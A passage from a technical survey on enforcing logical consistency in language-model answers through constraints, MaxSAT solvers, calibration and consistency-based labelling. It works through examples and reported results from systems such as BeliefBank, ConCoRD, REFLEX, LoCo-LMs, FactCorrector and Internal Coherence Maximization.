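More complicated rewordings cause similar trouble. Gu and Chen found that GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original and the reworded question correctly 98.7% of the time when the rewording only put the sentence in the passive voice, but 72.4% of the time when the rewording changed "if A then B" to "if not B then not A". High reasoning effort raised the second figure to 94.5%.

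### Where the constraints come from

Writing constraints by hand takes little work when they follow from the meaning of a word, because one rule about "higher than" covers every pair of mountains. Constraints about facts take much more work. For their question bundles, Salla and colleagues wrote 390 sets of premises and had three people trained in formal logic label the answers independently. Most errors in handwritten constraints come from forgotten exceptions, and the constraints also leave out whatever the writer didn't think of.

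A knowledge base supplies more rules for less effort. Kassner and colleagues built most of BeliefBank from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts. They chose 121 common concepts, turned facts such as "dog, has a, tail" into rules, and removed the incorrect rules by hand. This gave 1,836 implications, and they added 388 pairs of mutually exclusive categories.

A model can satisfy every implication by answering "false" to everything. Kassner and colleagues therefore added weaker rules in the other direction, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog, or a cat, or…", naming every animal in the collection with a tail. These rules are reliable only if the list of animals is complete.

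A third source of constraints is an *entailment model*, a program trained to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It doesn't require anyone to write rules, but it has to compare the statements in pairs. A thousand statements make 999,000 ordered pairs, and if the program wrongly reported a link in 1% of them, it would add about 10,000 false constraints. Comparing only statements about the same subject reduces the computation and the number of false constraints.

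Some of these errors can be detected without labels. Contradiction is symmetric, so an entailment model that labels A as contradicting B should also label B as contradicting A. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027) found in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* that a widely used model did this 92.8% of the time, and that its implications were transitive 97.0% of the time. Links that pass these checks can still be incorrect, since a model can be wrong in both directions.

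Estimated constraints can still work better than handmade ones. Mitchell and colleagues tested both on the BeliefBank questions, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true statements that a system accepts with the share of its accepted statements that are true. The smaller of their two question-answering models scored 0.831 by itself, 0.862 with the BeliefBank rules and 0.914 with constraints from an entailment model. Its answers were slightly more consistent with the BeliefBank rules (93.4%) than with the entailment model's constraints (92.0%). The lower F1 with the BeliefBank rules is surprising because Kassner and colleagues had used those same rules to work out many of the test labels, a kind of leak that a later section discusses. The entailment model's constraints may work better because the model judges each pair of statements separately, and so can leave out a general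 rule where it doesn't apply.

The easiest source of constraints is the language model itself. Kassner and colleagues suggested asking it questions such as "Can an entity be an animal and a plant?" and using the answers as constraints, but they did not test the idea and warned that it could add noise. The larger risk is that the constraints will contain the same errors they are supposed to correct. A model that treats whales as fish may also write the rule "if X is a whale, X has gills", which makes the mistake harder to remove. Using a different model to write the constraints is safer, and in either case it helps to check a sample of them against known answers.

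Language models can also make mistakes when they translate sentences into logic. Salla and colleagues had a model restate each of its answers as a logical formula, and human checkers found about 93% of the formulas correct. Most of the others had an extra variable or left out a fact.

### Rules with exceptions

A constraint should be hard only if an exception is impossible, as with "If A is higher than B, B is not higher than A". "Birds fly" has exceptions, so it should not be a hard constraint. Linguists call sentences like this *generics*, and *Know your exceptions* (2024) notes that they don't indicate how many individuals they are true of. *Penguins Don't Fly* (Allaway, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "sharks attack swimmers", which sounds acceptable although attacks are uncommon. How natural a sentence sounds therefore doesn't show how strong the rule is. The paper also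 points out that common-sense databases contain many generics but rarely list the exceptions, so a program that relies on them can infer that penguins fly.

Suppose a model gives "a penguin is a bird" a local score of 0.98 and "a penguin can fly" a local score of 0.10 (these numbers are invented). The model gets both right when asked about them separately. A constraint requires that if a penguin is a bird, it can fly. The last two columns show the joint probabilities with a hard constraint and with a soft one that applies a factor of 0.05 for a violation.

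| A penguin is a bird | A penguin can fly | Product of local scores | Hard rule | Soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.098 | 0.831 | 0.605 |
| true | false | 0.882 | 0 (forbidden) | 0.272 |
| false | true | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| false | false | 0.018 | 0.153 | 0.111 |

The hard rule forbids the correct answers, and in the most probable assignment penguins can fly. The marginal probability that a penguin can fly rises from 0.10 to 0.85.

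Softening the rule isn't always enough. Someone who thinks that 95% of birds fly might well choose a factor of 0.05, and the wrong answers would still score higher. The correct answers score higher only if the factor is above 0.11, the ratio of the two local scores for flying (0.10 to 0.90).

Adding another question can help. Suppose the model also accepts "penguins are flightless" with a local score of 0.95, and a negation constraint connects this to "a penguin can fly". With the soft rule, the correct answers now have the highest score, 0.042 against 0.017 for the next best set. With the hard rule, the highest-scoring set has penguins as flightless and unable to fly, and therefore not birds. The true answers break the hard rule, so any set that satisfies it contains an error, and the extra question only changes which true answer the method rejects.

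A better fix is to write the exceptions into the rule, so that it applies to birds other than penguins, ostriches and so on. Programs can help find these exceptions. Allaway and colleagues used a small language model and filters trained on human judgments to generate 6,297 exceptions for about 650 generics.

Soft rules can also cause errors by adding up. In BeliefBank, the question-answering model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. It also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linked such facts to being a cat. Together, these rules outweighed a strong rule that rats are not felines, so the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat". Kassner and colleagues tuned the weights on 1,072 statements with known answers, but they used only one weight for the reversed implications and one for all the other rules, so they could not lower the weight of a single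 bad rule.

### Why coverage matters

Joint inference can't correct a judgment that appears in no constraint. Its local score is a factor in the joint score that doesn't depend on the other answers, so the judgment's marginal probability stays equal to its local score.

Constraints also don't change a set of answers that already satisfies them. The model's most probable answers to the separate questions have the highest possible product of local scores. If they break no constraint, they incur no penalty, so together they are also the most probable assignment, and the method keeps them even if several are wrong. The marginal probabilities may still change.

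Dong and colleagues draw several answers to one question and look for links where one answer implies another, as "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century". They use these links to estimate how uncertain the model is. On average across eight models, the share of questions with at least one such link ranged from 64% on TriviaQA to 93% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set used here for general knowledge.

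Without such links, the method gives the same result as an older method that only groups answers with the same meaning. When fewer than half of the questions had links, it was hardly better than the older method at detecting wrong answers. When more than 70% had links, it scored up to 0.07 higher on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

### How often models contradict themselves

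The amount of material for joint inference depends on how often a model's answers conflict. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models which of two items came earlier, for every pair in a set and in both orders. A set of 20 items has 190 pairs, which makes 380 questions. If all the answers are consistent, the items can be put in a sequence that agrees with every answer. The researchers looked for the sequence that disagreed with the fewest answers and reported the number of disagreements as a percentage of the 190 pairs. GPT-4o's figure for works of art was 4.2%, so about 8 of its 380 answers disagreed with the sequence. The researchers used an approximate method to find the sequence, so the true figures may be lower.

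They also described ten relationships in a four-generation family of 11 people and asked the models to work out the others. Here they compared the answers with the correct family tree, so the last column shows errors, not self-contradictions.

| Model | Works of art | Ancient figures | Recent figures | Kinship errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 13.7% |
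| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 (16B) | 56.4% | 83.7% | 64.4% | 84.3% |

The "ancient" figures included obscure medieval writers, while the recent ones included Michael Jackson and Steve Jobs. The three stronger models contradicted themselves much more often about the ancient figures, which suggests that conflicts are more common where a model knows less. This is encouraging for joint inference, because conflicts would then help identify weak answers.

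The benchmark by Salla and colleagues, from April 2026, tests reasoning from stated premises. Its 390 sets of premises cover relationships, schedules, rules such as who may access what, and cases with too little information to decide. Each bundle has about five questions, and the model has to say whether each statement follows from the premises, contradicts them or is unknown. Answering directly, the five models that the researchers tested most fully got 74% to 80% of answers right, but only 46% to 56% of the bundles were free of contradiction. (For DeepSeek-R1, the best of them, another table in the paper gives 68% and 62% instead of 80% and 56%, without explaining the difference.)

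These figures also give a rough estimate of how often wrong answers violate no constraint. If each answer had an independent 80% chance of being right, about a third of five-question bundles would contain no errors. But 56% of DeepSeek-R1's bundles contained no contradictions, so nearly a quarter of all its bundles would have had at least one wrong answer but no contradictions. The real share is probably smaller, because errors tend to cluster in the harder cases.

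Some of these hidden errors may be wrong "unknown" answers, which never cause a contradiction. Gu and Chen found many errors of this kind when they raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort. On 250 questions about "all" and "some", the model answered "cannot be determined" 119 times and was wrong every time. At the lower setting it had done so only five times. These mistakes cancelled out its improvement on questions with several negations, so its overall score stayed the same.

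Base models, which matter most for eliciting knowledge without labels, do badly on some of these tests. Richardson and colleagues tested 12 of them, with up to 14 billion parameters, by measuring the probability of a given next word in related sentences. For example, "dog" should be a likely ending for "a golden retriever is a" and an unlikely one for "a golden retriever is not a". The models did better than chance on only 16% to 23% of the negation examples.

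On implication and transitivity, larger models often did worse. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of transitivity examples on which the model beat chance fell from 81% for the smallest model to 40% for the largest. The larger models tended to give the specific word ("dog") a higher probability than the general one ("mammal"), although every dog is a mammal. This may reflect which word people usually write more than what the model has learned. Richardson and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to allow for the number of plausible endings, but direct true-or-false questions are still a safer source of local scores.

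### Adding questions to connect isolated ones

When a judgment has no constraints, asking more questions can add some. For example, if the only question is whether Mount Kenya is higher than Mont Blanc, asking it in reverse adds an asymmetry constraint, and comparing both mountains with Kilimanjaro adds transitivity constraints. Asking whether each one is higher than 5,000 metres may be even better, because if Mount Kenya is and Mont Blanc isn't, the answer follows.

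A program can generate the questions from an existing list of general rules. Kassner and colleagues replaced the variable X in every relevant rule with an entity such as "poodle", which produced statements such as "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle has a tail". Doing this for 85 animals and plants gave them 12,525 statements, or about 147 for each. For a single statement, it is enough to find the rules that mention it and ask about the other statements in those rules.

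Another way is to ask the same question about a different subject, as Mitchell and colleagues did with the capitals of Afghanistan and Georgia. When each question has only one correct answer, a program can look for other subjects that the model's answer would fit better and ask the same question about them.

Dense connections help most when errors are scattered. Lin and colleagues took the correct comparisons between US states, reversed some at random and looked for the order that best fit the result. When they reversed only a few, they recovered nearly all of the correct order. A model's errors are less random, so the same number of questions will usually correct fewer of them.

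Comparing every pair of 20 items takes 380 questions, and comparing every pair of 200 items takes 39,800. Asking whether each item is above or below a few fixed values takes far fewer. The most useful questions to add are ones the model can answer reliably and for different reasons than the original question. Simple rewordings add little, because a model that is wrong about a fact will probably be wrong however the question is phrased.

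## Finding the most probable consistent answers with a solver

Once the model has answered the questions and someone has written the constraints, we need to find the set of answers with the highest joint score. A person can list the eight possible sets of answers for three statements, but the roughly 147 statements about each animal in BeliefBank have more than 10⁴⁴. A program called a *MaxSAT solver* can find the best set without trying them all.

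### Turning answers into weighted clauses

A *clause* is a list of statements, or their negations, joined by "or". "If X, then Y" becomes "not X, or Y", and "X and Y are not both true" becomes "not X, or not Y". In *weighted MaxSAT*, every clause has a weight, and the solver looks for the set of answers that minimizes the total weight of the false clauses.

The joint score is a product, while MaxSAT adds up penalties, so the translation uses logarithms. If a statement's local score is $p$, changing its answer from "true" to "false" multiplies the joint score by $(1-p)/p$. This lowers the logarithm of the joint score by

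$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is called the *log-odds* of the answer. Each answer therefore becomes a clause containing one statement, with its log-odds as the weight. If $p$ is below one half, the log-odds are negative, and the clause contains the statement's negation with the sign of the weight reversed. As in Markov logic, a soft constraint that multiplies the joint score by $g$ when broken gets the weight $-\ln g$, and a hard constraint gets an infinite weight. With these weights, the set of answers with the lowest total penalty is the most probable assignment.

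Suppose a model gives "a bat is a bird" a local score of 0.90, "a bat has feathers" 0.20 and "a bat is a mammal" 0.80. The hard constraints are that birds have feathers and that nothing is both a bird and a mammal.

| Clause | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A bat is a bird | Score of 0.90 | ln 9 = 2.20 |
| A bat does not have feathers | Score of 0.20 | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| A bat is a mammal | Score of 0.80 | ln 4 = 1.39 |
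| A bat is not a bird, or it has feathers | Birds have feathers | Infinite |
| A bat is not a bird, or it is not a mammal | Nothing is both | Infinite |

When asked each question separately, the model wrongly accepts that a bat is a bird. It answers the other two questions correctly, but the three answers together break both constraints. Five sets of answers satisfy the constraints. The last two columns give their joint scores, before dividing by $Z$, when the first score is 0.90 and when it is 0.97.

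| Bird | Feathers | Mammal | First score 0.90 | First score 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | true | **0.064** | 0.0192 |
| true | true | false | 0.036 | **0.0388** |
| false | true | true | 0.016 | 0.0048 |
| false | false | false | 0.016 | 0.0048 |
| false | true | false | 0.004 | 0.0012 |

If "a bat is a bird" has a score of 0.90, the solver selects the true answers. Rejecting that statement adds a penalty of 2.20, while keeping it means changing both of the other answers, which adds a penalty of 2.77.

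A solver can reach this result without making the table. Many solvers, including RC2, which several of the systems below use, start by assuming that every answer can be kept. They then look for a small group of clauses that can't all be true, called a *core*. Here the first core might be "bird" and "no feathers". At least one of them must be rejected, so the total penalty is at least 1.39, the smaller of the two weights. The solver subtracts 1.39 from both, which leaves "bird" with 0.81. The next core is "bird" and "mammal", which adds 0.81 and raises the minimum penalty to 2.20. Rejecting "bird" resolves both conflicts with a penalty of exactly 2.20, so no other set of rejections can have a lower one.

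### How a higher score turns one error into three

If the first score rises to 0.97, then in the highest-scoring set of answers a bat is a bird, has feathers and is not a mammal. Joint inference therefore produces three errors, where the model made only one when asked the questions separately.

To find where this happens, let $p$ be the score for "a bat is a bird". The wrong set wins when

$$p\times0.2\times0.2>(1-p)\times0.8\times0.8$$

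which simplifies to $p/(1-p)>16$, or $p>16/17\approx0.941$. The 16 is the product of the odds of the two correct answers, 4 to 1 each. A wrong answer survives if its own odds are higher than the combined odds of the answers it would force to change.

Judging each answer by its marginal probability doesn't remove the problem. With a first score of 0.95, "a bat is a bird" has a marginal probability of 0.43 and would be correctly rejected. But "a bat has feathers" rises to 0.55 and "a bat is a mammal" falls to 0.45, so two of the three answers would still be wrong.

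### Calibrating the local scores

The solver treats a score of 0.90 as odds of 9 to 1 and a score of 0.97 as odds of about 32 to 1, so small differences between high scores matter. Scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the model is right, so that nine in ten answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. If a model gives scores of 0.97 to answers that are right only 90% of the time, the solver will need too much conflicting evidence to change the wrong ones. This problem gets worse as scores approach 1.

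The direct remedy is to take questions with known answers, group the model's answers by score, and replace each score with the share of answers in its group that were right. A common shortcut, *temperature scaling*, divides all the log-odds by the same number. When every constraint is hard, this can't change the most probable assignment, because it shrinks all the penalties by the same factor. In the bat example with a first score of 0.97, halving the log-odds reduces the penalties from 3.48 and 2.77 to 1.74 and 1.39, and the wrong set is still the most probable. Temperature scaling does affect marginal probabilities and the balance between answers and soft constraints. But to fix the bat example, the correction has to shrink the highest scores more than the moderate ones, or treat different kinds of answer separately.

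There can be good reason to treat "yes" and "no" answers separately. Kassner and colleagues found that Macaw, the question-answering model they used for BeliefBank, accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted "a poodle is a bathroom". A "yes" from Macaw was therefore weak evidence, with log-odds of about 0.16 on average, while a "no" was almost always right.

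The systems described below didn't all use log-odds as weights. BeliefBank used the model's confidence multiplied by a constant. REFLEX, a later system, used $e^{9(c-1)}$, where $c$ is the model's confidence in its answer, because its model's raw scores clustered near 0 and 1. The three weightings give different results on the bat example with hard constraints.

| Weight | Cost of rejecting "bird" (0.90) | Cost of rejecting "bird" (0.97) | Cost of changing the other two | Wrong set wins above |
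|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2.20 | 3.48 | 2.77 | 0.941 |
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.60 | Never |
| REFLEX formula | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.877 |

Plain confidence does best here because no weight can exceed 1, so a single answer can never outweigh two reasonably confident ones. The same limit would hurt if the single, more confident answer were correct. Only log-odds give the most probable assignment, and only if the scores are calibrated. When they are not, capping the weights is a simple safeguard.

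If the scores are a base model's probabilities for the next word, they also need the rescaling that Richardson and colleagues used. In one of their examples, a small model assigned "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", though the completed sentence is true. About 53 continuations were plausible, so the correction multiplies the odds by 53. For a yes-or-no question, dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" is enough, but the result still needs checking against known answers.

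### Solvers from BeliefBank to REFLEX

BeliefBank (2021) showed large gains in both consistency and accuracy. Kassner and colleagues asked Macaw questions about 85 animals and plants in ten batches, and after each batch the solver Z3 revised all the answers so far. They measured consistency as the share of rules that the answers satisfied, counting only rules whose "if" part was true according to those answers. They measured accuracy with F1 because most of the statements were false, so a model could get most of them right by always answering "no".

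By the end, the solver had raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% and F1 from 0.693 to 0.858. In one typical correction, Macaw had classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as "a pine is a tree", so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

After the first batch, consistency was 98.2%, but F1 was 0.723, about 0.03 higher than for the model's own answers. Over the next nine batches, consistency fell slightly while F1 kept rising. With few answers to compare, the solver could remove nearly every contradiction but often had little evidence about which answer to change.

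Kassner and colleagues also tried a method without a solver, in which they added three of the model's relevant earlier answers to each new question. For example, Macaw wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, but it answered correctly when the question included the statement that swallows are not fish. This method achieved about 60% of the solver's gain in F1, but consistency reached only 81.0%. Using both methods gave an F1 of 0.866, barely better than the solver alone.

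BeliefBank needed people to supply the rules. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, had the model produce its own material for the solver. Given the question "War cannot have a tie?", they asked GPT-3 to complete both "True, because" and "False, because". They then asked GPT-3 whether each explanation was true and whether its negation was true. If it gave the same answer to both, they asked for explanations of that explanation, and discarded any branch that still failed the test at the second level. The weight of a surviving explanation $E$ was

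$$w_E=\frac{p(\text{true}\mid E)-p(\text{true}\mid \text{not }E)}{p(\text{true}\mid E)+p(\text{true}\mid \text{not }E)}$$

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for both a statement and its negation, the weight is zero. This keeps a model that answers "true" to everything from skewing the solver's results, provided the model handles negation properly. A separate entailment model identified which explanations supported or contradicted each other, and the RC2 solver chose the final answers.

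The method did well on three sets of true-or-false questions about common sense and facts. The table compares it with asking GPT-3 directly and with voting over 20 samples.

| Questions | Direct answer | Voting | Maieutic prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Com2Sense | 58.1% | 61.4% | 72.5% |
| CSQA 2.0 | 54.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| CREAK | 60.3% | 70.5% | 85.2% |

Jung and colleagues did not report how often the answers broke constraints before and after solving, so these are gains in accuracy only. Two variations tested on Com2Sense help explain the gains. With only one level of explanations, accuracy was 61.3%, about the same as voting, so the gain over voting depended on the extra level. When they replaced the entailment model with links based on GPT-3's own probabilities, accuracy fell to 65.6%. More than half of the gain over voting therefore depended on a second model, trained on labelled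 examples of entailment.

ConCoRD, Mitchell and colleagues' system, also took its constraints from an entailment model and used log-odds as weights. To handle questions with more than two possible answers, it has the model propose several answers to each question. Each becomes a true-or-false statement, and a hard constraint requires exactly one of them to be true. A setting called β balances the model's answers against the constraints. At 1 the solver ignores the constraints, and at 0 it ignores the model's confidence. Mitchell and colleagues chose β using questions with known answers and found that β mattered more than the threshold for discarding doubtful constraints.

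On the BeliefBank questions, the smaller Macaw model's F1 rose from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. The larger model's F1 rose from 0.855 to 0.931 and its consistency from 87.1% to 94.7%. (The smaller model's starting F1 was 0.693 in the BeliefBank paper, so scores are comparable only within a paper.) The gain was smaller on questions about pictures, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?". Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6% for one model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for another. The solver could choose only between each model's two most likely answers. Perfect choices would have given 82.4% and 88.2%, so the solver achieved less than a third of the possible improvement for each model.

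Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, relied most on the model itself. Their system, REFLEX, turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement and asks the model for reasons that would imply it, then for reasons behind those reasons, up to five levels deep. The model also scores every statement and every step of reasoning. REFLEX adds the negation of each statement and a constraint that one option must be right, then passes the result to the RC2 solver. A typical question produces about 600 statements and rules, which the solver processes in less than a millisecond, whereas each call to the model takes about two seconds.

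In one example, the model accepted that both giraffes and spiders give live birth, and was more confident about spiders. Its support for the answer about spiders was that spiders are rodents and rodents give live birth. Other answers contradicted this, and the solver rejected the claim that spiders give live birth.

Such corrections made little difference to the overall score.

| Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
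|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (339) | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA (500) | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz (784) | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The accuracy changes amount to about two more correct answers on the first set, five more on the second and two fewer on the third. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points on the separate questions that the researchers used to tune the system's settings, so most of that gain did not carry over to new questions.

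The researchers examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of cases, it lacked a rule it needed, such as that a person can live with one lung. In another 30%, the solver kept the model's false beliefs because the model assigned them high confidence or nothing contradicted them. In one case, the model correctly answered that river deltas do not always provide fresh water. But it also assigned high confidence to the claims that a delta is a kind of reservoir and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the correct answer to a wrong one.

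Accuracy rose when the constraints came from a public database or a separately trained entailment model, and stayed flat when the question-answering model supplied everything. This suggests that much of the earlier gain came from information that the model's own answers did not contain. The comparison is loose because the questions and models differed, and because the BeliefBank rules also helped produce many of its test labels. However, links based on GPT-3's own probabilities improved accuracy by about four points over voting, so information from the model itself can sometimes help.

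### Training the constraints into the model

A solver leaves the model unchanged, so it has to run again for every new set of questions. The alternative is to train the model until its separate answers obey the constraints. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, did this with models they call LoCo-LMs. They used a training penalty from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017):

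$$L=-\ln\sum_{y\ \text{allowed}}\ \prod_i f_i(y_i)$$

The sum is the total score of all sets of answers that satisfy the constraints, which is the $Z$ of the joint score when the constraints are hard. In the bat example with a first score of 0.90, the sum is 0.136, so the penalty is 2.0. The penalty would be zero if the model gave no probability to sets that violate the constraints.

This penalty falls whenever the answers become more compatible, whether or not they become more accurate. Training adjusts the scores in small steps. When "a bat is a bird" has a score of 0.90, the penalty pushes its log-odds down three times as hard as it pushes each of the other two answers in the wrong direction. When the score is 0.97, the push on each of the two correct answers is slightly stronger than the push on the wrong one. So an overconfident error can misdirect training in much the same way as it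 misdirects the solver.

Calanzone and colleagues recognised that the penalty could make a model less accurate, so they combined it with known facts. If the training data include the fact that a daffodil is a flower, and a rule says that flowers are mortal, the penalty reaches zero only if the model treats "daffodils are mortal" as true. Because LoCo-LMs are trained on known facts, the method is supervised, unlike the solvers, which used known answers only to choose a few settings, if at all.

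They trained the smaller Macaw model on facts about seven animals and plants and tested it on the 85 in BeliefBank. In the main experiment, they trained it only on facts that appear in the "if" part of a rule. Consistency rose from 83% to 99% and F1 from 0.81 to 0.96, compared with 91% and 0.91 for ConCoRD. With ordinary training on the same facts, F1 fell to 0.03 because the model learned to answer "false" to almost everything.

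The advantage depended on how many labelled facts were available. The next table shows the results when the researchers trained on a random share of all the facts about the seven animals and plants.

| Share of facts | Consistency, ordinary training | Consistency, LoCo-LM | F1, ordinary training | F1, LoCo-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 92% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 90% | 93% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
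| 75% | 98% | 98% | 0.97 | 0.95 |

From 10% onwards, LoCo-LMs were at least as consistent as the ordinary models but slightly less accurate. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 18 tasks for other kinds of neural network. Adding the same penalty changed average F1 by 0 to 0.02 when the constraints were correct. The largest gains, 0.11 to 0.15, were on sudoku, where the rules determine most of the answer.

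### What outside evidence adds

In the bat example, one reliable fact is enough to correct all three answers. If a reference book states that bats are mammals, that statement becomes a hard constraint. The solver must then reject "a bat is a bird", however high its score, and it restores the model's original answer to "a bat has feathers", which was right. The model's other answers can't rule out a statement in this way, because the solver can always reject them instead.

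Less reliable evidence can also help. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) splits the odds between two conclusions into a part from the model and a part from the evidence. When the first score is 0.97, the odds favour the wrong set by about 2 to 1, so evidence that favours the right set by more than that will reverse the result. If the score is 0.999, the evidence has to favour the right set by more than 62 to 1. The system also has to find the evidence. If a conclusion depends on five facts and a search finds each one 95% of the time, it will find all five only 77% of the time, assuming independent failures.

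Kassner and colleagues tried a small version of this in BeliefBank. After the first batch, a person corrected all the wrong answers, about six on average. Not counting the corrected answers, F1 and consistency were each two points higher at the end than without the corrections.

The solver-based system that Salla and colleagues published in April 2026 uses written premises that the model must treat as given. The solver checks each answer against the premises and the earlier answers. If they conflict, it identifies a core of incompatible answers, which the model sees before trying again. After two failed attempts, the answer becomes "unknown". The system does not use the model's confidence and prefers the repair that withdraws the fewest earlier answers, which favors an early mistake over a later correct answer.

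Asking the models to reason step by step, without a solver, produced most of the accuracy gain that these repairs did. For all five models, step-by-step reasoning came within one percentage point of the accuracy of the repaired answers. But only 50% to 60% of the resulting bundles were free of contradiction, compared with 88% to 94% after repair.

*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) uses a solver differently. The language model reads a problem, such as a scheduling task, and writes a program that states the problem's constraints and preferences. A MaxSAT solver then finds the best solution. This avoids relying on the model's reasoning, but it doesn't reveal what the model knows, because the solver doesn't use the model's answers.

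*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, January 2026) collects outside evidence automatically. It uses a language model to split a long answer into single claims, then searches the web for passages about each claim. Another model estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts the claims and the other passages. These links form a constraint graph.

FactCorrector computes the marginal probability of each claim instead of using a MaxSAT solver. Every claim starts at 0.5, so its log-odds are zero and the model's confidence in it has no effect. Passages from reliable sources start at 0.99. If such a passage contradicts the claim "a bat is a bird", and the link between them has a probability of 0.95, the claim's probability falls to about 0.06. FactCorrector labels a claim true if its probability is above 0.5 and false if it is below. A claim with no relevant evidence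 stays at 0.5 and counts as unverified. A language model then rewrites the answer using the evidence against the false claims, and the process repeats until the answer is good enough or stops improving.

A test on short biographies, which compared FactCorrector with two simpler methods, shows how much the evidence matters. One method asked the model to correct the text from its own knowledge, and the other gave it search results for the original question but no graph. The figures are relative gains, meaning the change in the share of supported claims divided by the average of the shares before and after correction.

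| Model | Own knowledge | Search results, no graph | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Granite 4.0 small | −0.03 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Correcting from the model's own knowledge made the text worse for two of the four models, while both methods that used search results improved it for all four. Those two methods each averaged about 0.39, so nearly all the benefit on this test came from the search results rather than the graph. The graph helped more on answers to questions from a history forum, which were already about 89% accurate. FactCorrector never lowered the score on those answers, whereas using search results without the graph lowered it for three of the four models.

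These scores come from the same assessment program that FactCorrector uses to find errors, so they probably overstate how well it works. In a small human study of 30 answers, which is a more independent check, people judged that the system had properly corrected 67% of the false claims but had failed to preserve 28% of the true ones.

Evidence can also mislead FactCorrector into changing true claims. In another experiment, the researchers gave it 100 true claims, each with some passages that supported it and some that contradicted it, so the right response was to leave every claim alone. A separate language model judged that FactCorrector preserved the meaning of 87% of the claims when it ran on Mixtral, 78% on Granite and 60% on Llama.

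## Using the model to score how well its labels fit together

Many tasks give a solver few constraints to use. For example, knowing which of two replies to a user is more helpful implies nothing about the next pair. *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), the method that Wen and colleagues used on the blog posts, uses the language model itself to connect the labels. It looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others.

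### The score

The method relies on *few-shot prompting*, which means putting some labelled examples in the model's input before the example it has to label. To measure the *mutual predictability* of a set of labels, a program hides one label, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms:

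$$\mathcal{P}(D)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D\setminus (x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label, and $D$ is the whole labelled set. The sum is never above zero, and is close to zero when all the labels follow one rule that the model recognises.

Labelling everything "true" is one such rule. ICM therefore also counts contradictions. The count $\mathcal{I}(D)$ goes through every example and every possible partner, so it counts each contradictory pair twice. The full score is

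$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The constraints are very simple. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ, and two replies can't each be better than the other.

The paper illustrates the score with four statements, in two opposing pairs. In the first pair, one statement is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the other is the reverse. The second pair does the same for hacking unit tests (cheating on the programs that check whether code works) and writing correct code. The table adds invented probabilities and uses $\alpha=50$, the value Wen and colleagues start with.

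| Lying | Honesty | Hacking tests | Correct code | Probability of each label given the other three | Contradictions counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | false | true | 0.95 | 0 | −10.3 |
| true | false | true | false | 0.80 | 0 | −44.6 |
| false | true | true | false | 0.50 | 0 | −138.6 |
| true | true | true | true | 0.96 | 4 | −12.2 |

The constraints allow the first three rows. In the third, honesty is more harmless than lying but cheating is more harmless than correct code, so no single idea of harmlessness explains the labels and the model can't predict them. The second row reverses every label in the first. It is just as orderly, and no constraint could separate the two. It scores lower only because the model associates "harmless" with honesty and correct code.

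The last row has the highest mutual predictability, and only the penalty for contradictions puts it behind the first. The margin is so small that if the probabilities in the last row were 0.97, it would score −10.1 and have the highest score. With $\alpha$ at 50, the penalty for a contradictory pair is equivalent to a soft constraint with a factor of 0.96 in the joint score, which is almost no penalty. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, and why they added a separate repair step.

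### The search

There are too many combinations of labels to score them all, so ICM searches them with a form of *simulated annealing*. To avoid getting stuck, it accepts some changes that lower the score early in the search, and fewer later.

1. *Random start.* The program picks eight examples, labels them at random and repairs any contradictions.

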